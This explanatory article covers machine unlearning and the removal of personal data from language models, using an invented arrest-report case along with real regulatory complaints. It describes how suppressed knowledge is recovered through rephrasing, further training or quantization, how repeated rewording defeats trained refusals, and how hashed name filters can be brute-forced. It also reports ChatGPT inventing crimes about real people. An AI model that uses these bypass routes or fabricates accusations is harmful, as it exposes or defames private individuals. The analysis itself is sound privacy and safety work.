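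Removing a page takes more retraining when the training data contains copies of it. If five copies of the arrest report are in random places, removing them all means retraining 4.5 shards on average. A developer could avoid this by putting near-duplicates in the same shard before training. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping data that is likely to attract requests, so crime reports could go into a small shard of their own. They warn that this could make a system's predictions less fair if certain groups of people are more likely to ask for removal.

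SISA worked well on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photos of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in a thousand categories, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The share of photos whose correct category was among the system's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points, because each model was trained on too few examples of each category.

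Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting every shard from a base model already trained on public data. With ten shards, the remaining loss was about four percentage points in the share of correct first guesses. This helps a hospital that adds patients' records to an existing model, because those records are only in the shards. But the base model would itself have learned from the public web, so this approach doesn't help the man named in the arrest report.

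A language model needs far more training data than an image classifier, and a system of 20 models would have to run all of them to produce each word. A developer also can't apply SISA to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes exact methods in general as very expensive for large models such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

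### Approximate methods

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more, this time to make the forget set less probable. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most of them try to reduce a total of this form:

$$J=\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda_r L_{\text{retain}}+\gamma\,\Omega$$

The forgetting loss, *L*<sub>forget</sub>, falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. *L*<sub>retain</sub> is the ordinary training loss on a sample of other text, and it rises if the model loses abilities the developer wants to keep. Ω is an optional penalty for moving too far from the original model. The developer chooses the weights λ<sub>f</sub>, λ<sub>r</sub> and γ to balance the three terms.

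Gradient ascent is the most direct choice of forgetting loss. Ordinary training raises the probability of each passage, and gradient ascent lowers it by reversing the sign of the loss:

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\log P_\theta(x)\right]$$

*F* is the forget set, *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the probability the model gives to passage *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over *F*. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the procedure can always reduce the loss further by making the passage less probable. The arrest report consists of ordinary words such as "police" and "shop", so if training goes on too long, the model can become worse at using those words anywhere.

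Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, deals with this by comparing the model with its original version:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here *P*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the original model gave to the passage, and β controls how quickly NPO's updates to the model shrink as the passage becomes less probable. The loss can't fall below zero. If *r* is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, NPO's gradient is 2*r*<sup>β</sup>/(1+*r*<sup>β</sup>) times the one used in gradient ascent. At the start *r* is 1 and the two gradients are equal. With β set to 1, NPO's gradient is 18% as large as gradient ascent's once the passage is a tenth as probable as before, and 2% as large once it is a hundredth as probable.

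Other methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it reads a prompt. LUNAR, for example, trains the model so that prompts about the forget set produce activations like those that normally lead it to say it doesn't know. A chatbot trained this way might say it has no information when asked about the man's arrest. Others scramble the activations so that the model's answers on the subject become unreliable.

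Yoon and colleagues object to calling any of these methods unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO suppress certain outputs, LUNAR trains a model to decline, and scrambling makes its output incoherent. A model trained without the arrest report would have no particular tendency to avoid the man's name or become incoherent when it is mentioned. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) also finds that existing methods conflict with the original definition of unlearning. The objection matters to someone who wants the text's influence removed, but less to someone who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating the story.

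### What the benchmarks measure

Yoon and colleagues examined several widely used benchmarks and found that they test different things under the same name:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main tests | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | How probable the right answer is relative to wrong ones | Yes |
| MUSE | A defined set of training text | Overlap with the original wording and answers, and membership inference | Only for membership inference |
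| RWKU | Real-world knowledge about famous people | Questions, gap-filling, membership inference and prompts designed to get around the unlearning | No |

TOFU's designers can be sure that the forget set is complete. According to *Unlearning What Matters*, the benchmark first trains a model on made-up questions and answers about fictional authors, so the model could not have learned the same facts from another website. This makes the comparison clean, but a good result on TOFU is weak evidence that unlearning would work for a news story with two mirrors and an unknown number of paraphrases.

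RWKU is more realistic because its subjects appear all over the web. For the same reason, it has no list of every page the model learned about them from, and no model trained without those pages for comparison. It measures how well a method keeps a model from giving known facts when someone tries hard to get them.

MUSE and many studies that use TOFU treat a lower score on the forget set as better, even without a retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues explain why this can mislead. A model that had never seen the arrest report might still guess, when asked about the break-in, that police arrested a local man, and the guess would overlap with the real text. A model that refuses every question would score zero and appear to have forgotten more, but its refusal might draw attention to the man.

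### How removed knowledge comes back

Unlearning methods that succeed on a fixed list of questions often fail when the test changes. Yoon and colleagues report that rephrasing a question or asking it in another language frequently recovers knowledge that a method appeared to remove. An early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books also left traces that later researchers found, according to *Unlearning What Matters*.

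Changes to the model can also undo unlearning. A small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back, sometimes even when the new text is about a different subject. Bogen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on unrelated, harmless text restored knowledge about biological hazards that an earlier procedure had suppressed.

Compression can have the same effect. Developers often use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Unlearning may change a weight only slightly, say from 0.52 to 0.54. Rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 in both cases, so the compressed model is the same as if unlearning had never happened. Quantization doesn't normally make a model forget, however. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) found almost no difference in the facts that models held about people after compression to four bits per weight, though recall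 dropped sharply at one and two bits.

The rate at which removed knowledge returns varies between studies. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, found that results depend on how a study chooses the forget set, what retained text it uses and which recovery attempts it makes. They concluded that tests on one version of a model can't establish that a removal survives later updates. A developer should therefore run the recovery tests right after unlearning and repeat them on the compressed and updated version that people use.

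### What a model holds about a named person

Before asking a developer to unlearn anything, the man would want to know whether the model associates him with the arrest. If the training data contained few copies of a page, the model may have learned no recoverable fact from it. Staufer's WikiMem provides a way to check, using more than 5,000 sentence templates that cover 243 kinds of fact about people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of". These are taken from Wikidata, an open database.

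WikiMem compares the probability a model assigns to a sentence containing the true fact with its probability when the fact is replaced by each of 100 false alternatives. For a biologist, the sentence would give her profession as "biologist" and then as "carpenter", "nurse" and so on. Asking a chatbot directly is a poor test because a correct answer might be a lucky guess.

A name alone can make some answers more likely, so the test also replaces the person's name with invented names that look similar. Staufer's full formula includes a further comparison with an unnamed person, but that part cancels out at the setting used in the study. The score for person *h* and answer *v* is then

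$$s(h,v)=\log P(h,v)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\tilde h_i,v)$$

where *P*(*h*, *v*) is the probability of the whole sentence and the *n* names with a tilde are the look-alikes. If the true answer scores higher than all the false ones, the test counts it as memorised in that wording.

Staufer tested 15 open models on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people with Wikidata entries, using five basic facts about each person and 11 wordings of each fact. The table gives the results for three of the models.

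| Model | Memorised, well-known people | Memorised, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no memorised facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

These percentages are higher when a model gives a fact consistently across different wordings of a question. If a fact counted as memorised whenever at least one wording produced it, Llama 3.1 8B's figure for well-known people would rise above 80%. Staufer suggests this looser count may be closer to the GDPR's focus on what someone could reasonably find out. It is also closer to the man's concern, since an employer needs only one question that produces the fact.

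The man could use the same method by comparing "burglary" with other offences in a sentence about his arrest. A high score would show that the model links him to burglary in particular, and the developer could repeat the test after unlearning. A low score would be less conclusive, because a different wording might reveal the link. He would also need access to the model's probabilities. Staufer notes that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct these from a commercial service, but the study covered only open models.

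The people in the study represent him poorly because even the lesser-known ones have a Wikidata entry, which combines information from many other sources. The study tested place of birth and occupation but not criminal history, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often models have memorized a local arrest.

### Building a forget set from a deleted page

Staufer points out that existing unlearning methods assume someone has already decided exactly what to forget. For a deleted page, even getting the text may be difficult. Gradient ascent and NPO calculate their losses from the text to be forgotten, so if the developer has promptly erased the arrest report from its files, as the man asked, it has no text to run them on.

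The developer could run the procedure before erasing the report, or ask the man for a copy of the story he wants removed. The developer would need the text again to test later versions of the model. Bogen and colleagues describe the same conflict for systems that suppress particular outputs, and compare it with Facebook's request that people upload the intimate images they wanted it to block. Hashing avoids that problem for images, but unlearning losses require readable text. Restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR may be the best legal basis for keeping a copy for this purpose.

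The developer then has to find the other copies. Suppose it puts the newspaper's version in the forget set but overlooks the two mirrors. The mirrors' copies then belong to the retain set, and if the sample used for *L*<sub>retain</sub> includes one of them, the procedure trains the model to both forget and remember the same story. Even perfect unlearning would not help much, since the resulting model would only match one trained on the mirrors' copies.

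Garg and colleagues, writing about data deletion in general, point out that a collector has to track where it uses each person's data from the beginning, or it won't know what to delete when a request arrives. Developers that discard web addresses and don't group near-duplicates before training make later removal much harder.

Paraphrases raise a different problem because the developer has to decide how far the request extends. A forget set with only the report's exact wording would miss a blogger's summary, while one with every page that names the man might make the model forget his plumbing business. Bogen and colleagues argue that no technical rule can set this limit. With photographs, for example, a developer would have to decide whether a request covers family pictures and pictures with the person only in the background.

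### When the fact has another lawful source

If a second local newspaper also covered the arrest and later added a note that prosecutors dropped the charges, it may be entitled to keep its story online. Unlearning would fully succeed under the formal definition even if the model could still describe the arrest from that story.

CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photos in which the character appeared. Bogen and colleagues found that the generator could still produce recognisable pictures of Mickey Mouse, even though the original source had been removed.

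A correction might serve the man better. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), an article in a Columbia University law journal, discusses using model editing for this purpose. The developer would train the model to replace a false statement or add missing information, in this case that prosecutors had dropped the charges. The model would not forget the arrest, and Hutson and colleagues say such edits offer no guarantee. But a correction would address the problem with the 2018 report, and the developer wouldn't have to find every page that mentions the arrest.

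### Models that people have already downloaded

A company that runs its own chatbot can replace the model behind it, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall them. It can release an unlearned version, as a dataset publisher can release a corrected dataset, but people can keep using the old one. Anyone with the new weights can also train them further or compress them, which are two of the ways removed knowledge can return.

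Someone with both versions of the model could even detect the removal. Hutson and colleagues describe research in which attackers compared a model's predictions before and after unlearning to work out whether a person's data had been in the training set. In some cases this worked better than attacking the original model alone. Someone who suspected that the man had once been arrested could check whether a sentence about the arrest had become less probable after unlearning. The developer could make the comparison less informative by handling many requests together, although the probability of each sentence would still change somewhat.

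### Can approximate unlearning satisfy the law?

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that unlearning can't be a general solution to legal problems with AI models, mainly because the law may require either removal of data or control over outputs, and methods for one don't reliably achieve the other. Suppressing outputs leaves information in the weights, so it would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required the removal of training data. Removing the data doesn't guarantee control over outputs. A model can produce a phone number after its developer has deleted every page containing it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

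A user can also put the missing information back by pasting a mirror's copy of the arrest report into a chatbot, and the model can then discuss it as if no unlearning had taken place. A model might also infer something private about a person by combining details in the prompt with what it has learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues add that both removal and suppression can affect unrelated answers in ways that are hard to predict.

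They don't conclude that unlearning is useless. They recommend that judges and regulators decide what counts as a reasonable best effort in each area of law and look at the steps a developer took, without expecting a perfect result.

Hutson and colleagues accept most of this analysis but are more willing to use approximate unlearning as part of a legal remedy. They argue that the response should be proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete models it had built from photos it had kept unlawfully. Deleting a language model because one person's data appears among billions of documents would be extreme, and targeted unlearning is a milder option.

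Regulators have not said how complete the forgetting must be. Hutson and colleagues think regulators might accept unlearning if the developer used the best available methods and the model no longer gave out the person's information deliberately or predictably, even if a small chance of a leak remained. A model that still produced someone's exact home address after unlearning would probably fail that standard. Zhang and colleagues list unlearning among the technical ways to implement the right to be forgotten, alongside differential privacy, model editing and restrictions on outputs.

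One objection to this approach is that a company could gather data unlawfully, benefit from it for years and then unlearn it when someone complained. Hutson and colleagues recognise this danger and say a regulator could still penalise the original collection. The objection is strongest when much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data, and weaker for one arrest report, which adds almost nothing to a model's abilities.

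In Europe, whether unlearning is legally sufficient depends partly on what someone could extract from the model. The European Data Protection Board uses this test to decide whether a model is anonymous, and does not require the model to match one trained from scratch, as the formal definition of unlearning does. Approximate unlearning could therefore pass the board's test without meeting the formal definition, if nobody making a serious attempt could extract the arrest. A retrained model could meet the definition and still fail the test because it had learned the story from a mirror.

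That makes recovery tests more useful to a regulator than a developer's description of its method. Xu and colleagues propose conditions that a developer should set before it starts:

$$V_{p,a,h}\le \epsilon_p,\qquad Q_h\ge\eta,\qquad D_h\le\kappa$$

*V* measures how much of the target's influence remains through route *p*, under attack *a*, after time *h*. *Q* measures how useful the model still is, and *D* measures unwanted changes to its other answers. The model passes only if it meets the limits for every route, attack and time on the developer's list, and the developer can't claim success if any test is missing. For the arrest report, the list might include questions in several languages, the compressed version of the model, and the version released six months later. If the model's weights are public, the developer should also test it after further training, because anyone can train it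 further.

Time limits may favour a combination of methods. Hutson and colleagues doubt that a company could wait a year to act on an objection. They suggest exact methods for removals with serious legal consequences and lighter restrictions for everyday use. Developers of commercial chatbots replace their models often, so a developer could suppress answers about the arrest now and leave every known copy of the report out of the next model's training data. This would exactly remove those copies if the next model did not start from the old weights and was not trained on the old model's answers.

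## How deployed chatbots suppress removed information

When someone asks OpenAI to remove personal information from ChatGPT, the company offers to keep that information out of the chatbot's answers. This is much quicker than retraining a model, and it doesn't depend on finding every copy of a deleted page. But the information can remain in the model's weights, and the model can still output it wherever the restriction doesn't apply.

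### What OpenAI does with a request

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that anyone can apply, with or without an account. Applicants prove their identity and explain why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI also asks for links to chats in which the information appeared. The man in the invented case would therefore have to question ChatGPT until it mentioned his arrest, and he could not easily complain about an answer that only an employer had seen.

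With such a chat, he would have a good case. For criminal allegations, OpenAI considers how much time has passed and whether the information reflects the outcome of the proceedings. It also considers whether the person is a private individual and whether the answer could harm their future opportunities. It can't investigate disputed facts itself, so he should send a document showing that prosecutors dropped the charges.

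In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI searched its training data for the person's email address and found nothing. It agreed to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, and the regulator closed the case nearly two years after the original request.

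That promise covers only future models and data that OpenAI can tie to the requester. OpenAI told the regulator that it has no index for looking people up in its training data. The arrest report contains only a name. When a requester has a common name, OpenAI tells them only whether the name appears in the data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

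The Canadian investigation concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. For newer models, OpenAI runs a program that masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. If the program worked on the arrest report, a model would learn that police had arrested someone for breaking into a shop, but not who. This could help the man more than the request form, because it would mask his name in the mirrors' copies without his having to find them.

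The program leaves some information about public figures in place, so it has to distinguish them from private people. Canada's federal regulator accepted that the program "may significantly reduce" the risk to private people, but relied on OpenAI's own account of how well it works. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta still found that the models they investigated did not meet their provinces' consent rules.

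### How an output filter works

An output filter is a program that checks a model's answer before the user sees it, without changing the model itself. The filter compares the answer with a list of things to block. If it finds a match, it replaces the answer or stops the conversation.

A filter's mistakes depend on what it looks for. These are three ways to block answers about the man's arrest:

| What the filter looks for | Answers it blocks by mistake | Answers it misses |
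|---|---|---|
| His full name | Anything about other people with that name | Misspellings and nicknames |
| His name near the word "arrested" | A namesake's arrest, or a correction saying that prosecutors dropped the charges | "Police took him into custody" |
| Any statement that a second model judges to be about his arrest | Similar cases that the second model confuses with his | Vague or indirect statements |

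The filter also has to check the question for the name. If an employer names the man and asks whether he was ever arrested, the chatbot can reply "Yes, in 2018", which contains no name for the filter to find.

Developers can also train a model to refuse. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private information, and that they did so 98% and 100% of the time, respectively, in an internal test, but it gave no evidence for those figures. The regulators also found that OpenAI defined private information more narrowly than the law does, and that it had no measure of whether the models would disclose rumours or opinions about people.

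A 2% failure rate matters when someone keeps rewording a request. If each wording had an independent 2% chance of working, a person who tried 35 would have about an even chance of getting the information.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not print the name David Mayer. It gave an error message and ended the chat. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

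ChatGPT had generated false accusations against at least two of these men. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. OpenAI eventually put a filter on his name, according to TechSpot. ChatGPT had also linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

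The filter blocked a name regardless of which person it referred to. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that typing a blocked name anywhere in a conversation ended the conversation, and that nobody could tell which David Mayer OpenAI had meant to block. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to write the pupil's school report. Particle News' *ChatGPT blocks certain names, raising concerns over AI content filters* mentions a possible attack in which someone hides a blocked name in a text to stop ChatGPT from processing it.

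If the man in the invented case shares his name with 199 other people, a block on the name would hide his arrest but also stop ChatGPT from discussing the others. One of them might be a surgeon whose qualifications patients want to check.

The block also applied only to OpenAI's own ChatGPT apps. It did not affect software that used the models through OpenAI's API, according to *3rd December 2024* (Willison, 2024). An employer using a recruitment program built on the same model could therefore have received answers that ChatGPT blocked.

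Blocking a name can attract attention to it. The Independent reported that users speculated that a David Mayer had made a GDPR request, though nobody confirmed this. OpenAI soon unblocked that name but initially left the others blocked. If the name of the man whose burglary charge was dropped produced an error message, an employer might suspect something worse than the charge.

OpenAI's tools have since become more selective. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the company said it could only block certain prompts. By 2026 OpenAI could block particular details about a public figure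 and leave the rest available, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. This could hide just a birthday, but it protects namesakes only if the software can tell which person an answer is about.

### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of a crime. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), sent to Norway's data protection authority that March, notes that the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons and was close on the age gap between them.

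Nobody has found a source for the murder story. noyb searched newspaper archives and other records without success, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. The true details in the story may have come from training data, but Holmen may have supplied some of them. He had asked about his brother earlier in the chat, and noyb released only a screenshot of the murder answer, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, while noyb said it could be reproduced in other accounts but had not published evidence.

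The arrest report is a preserved claim, because it comes from a document that a developer can look for, delete and use as a forget set. The murder story appears to be an invented claim, with no document to delete. Training a new model without any pages about Holmen might not prevent another false story, since a model can still make up claims about a person who is almost absent from its training data. An output filter can suppress both kinds of claim because it works regardless of where an answer came from.

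Some false answers mix true and false details. Hood was involved in a bribery case, but ChatGPT misstated his role. It also described a court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about, according to heise. Deleting accurate articles about either man would have been a poor remedy.

To check whether a chatbot invented a story or learned it from training data, a person can search public training data for the story and ask the chatbot again in new chats with web search turned off. An invented story is more likely to change between answers, although a model can also repeat the same mistake each time.

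noyb based its complaint on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and train the model further to give accurate results about Holmen, and suggested a fine. Regulators would first have to treat an invented story as personal data. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, this depends on whether the answer appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer named a real man and read like a news summary, so it should qualify.

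OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, and noyb attributes this change to its newer ability to search the web. Ireland's regulator had taken over the complaint by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

### Apertus's plan for a shared filter

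OpenAI can install a filter on its own servers. Apertus's developers publish their model's weights, so the people who run the model would have to install any filter themselves.

In the model card for version 1.0, *Apertus-70B-2509*, Swiss AI promised an output filter reflecting the deletion requests the developers had received. It advised users to download and apply the filter every six months, but said none was available yet. The use policy, as quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, describes the filter as a file of hash values.

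The policy does not specify what each hash would represent. If it represented a name, the filter could work like this:

1. The developers compute a hash of the man's name and add it to the file without the name itself.
2. A company running Apertus downloads the file.
3. When the model writes an answer, the company's software computes a hash of each pair of neighbouring words.
4. If one matches a hash in the file, the software removes those words or blocks the answer.

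Hashing hides a photo well because nobody can guess every possible photo, but names are easy to guess. 10,000 first names and 100,000 surnames make a billion combinations. A computer that tests a million a second would test them all in about 17 minutes and produce a list of people who had asked for deletion. The developers could add a secret value to each name before hashing it, but every user of the filter would need that value, so an attacker could get it too.

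A deliberately slow hash would help a little. If each hash took a tenth of a second to compute, testing a billion names on one processor would take about three years. But the filter would also need about 30 seconds to check a 300-word answer, and an employer who suspected a particular man would need to test only his name.

Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model card for the 2026 version, confirms that there is still no output filter. Swiss AI now plans instead to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year, which avoids publishing a file that could expose the people who made requests. It advises users to download the new weights every six months.

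Xu and colleagues explain that version 1.5 began with the weights of version 1.0, so it could still keep some of what version 1.0 had learned from pages the developers have since removed.

Users can also ignore the updates, since Swiss AI only advises people to install them. Version 1.5's developers record who accepts the use policy before downloading, which gives them a way to send notices, but its Apache 2.0 licence allows people to pass the weights on. A commenter in the forum thread argued that anyone who receives version 1.0 this way has to follow only the licence, not the use policy. Someone who gets a copy from a friend may never hear about a new version, and a company that has built a product on the old one has to test the replacement before switching.

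### When a chatbot searches the web

A chatbot with web search sends a query to a search tool and adds text from matching pages to the prompt. The model can then use that text along with what it learned in training. A mirror's copy of the arrest report can therefore appear in an answer even if it was never in any training set, and unlearning would not prevent this.

In the Canadian regulators' tests, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5, which had no search. The two models also differed in other ways, so search may not explain the whole difference. Search can make answers more accurate, as it seems to have done for Holmen. When OpenAI tested GPT-5-Thinking on biographies of notable people, its error rate was 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it.

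OpenAI also handles correction requests by having the model search for current information about the person. This works only if a page with the correct information is online. The newspaper in the invented case deleted its story instead of adding that prosecutors had dropped the charges, so a search might find only the mirrors' copies from 2018. The regulators also noted that search isn't always active, so an answer may not include the correction.

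A chatbot may quote a page that is no longer online, because search engines store copies of the pages they index and a search tool can pass a stored copy to the chatbot. For example, if a programmer makes a public GitHub repository private after a search engine has copied it, visitors to the link get an error. A chatbot that uses the stored copy could still reveal a password from the code until the search engine updates or deletes that copy.

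If a search engine removes the page from its index and deletes its stored copy, chatbots that rely on that engine can no longer get the page from it. Delisting under the *Google Spain* ruling removes the page only from results for searches of the man's name, so a chatbot asked about him might still find the report by searching for burglaries in his town in 2018. Other search engines have their own indexes, so he would need to send each of them a request.

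Neither kind of removal stops a chatbot from opening a URL that a user gives it, including one for a Wayback Machine capture. OpenAI tells applicants to contact websites and search engines separately. It also asks for the URLs that ChatGPT cited, which suggests it can block particular pages as sources. A block on one mirror's URL would not cover the other mirror.
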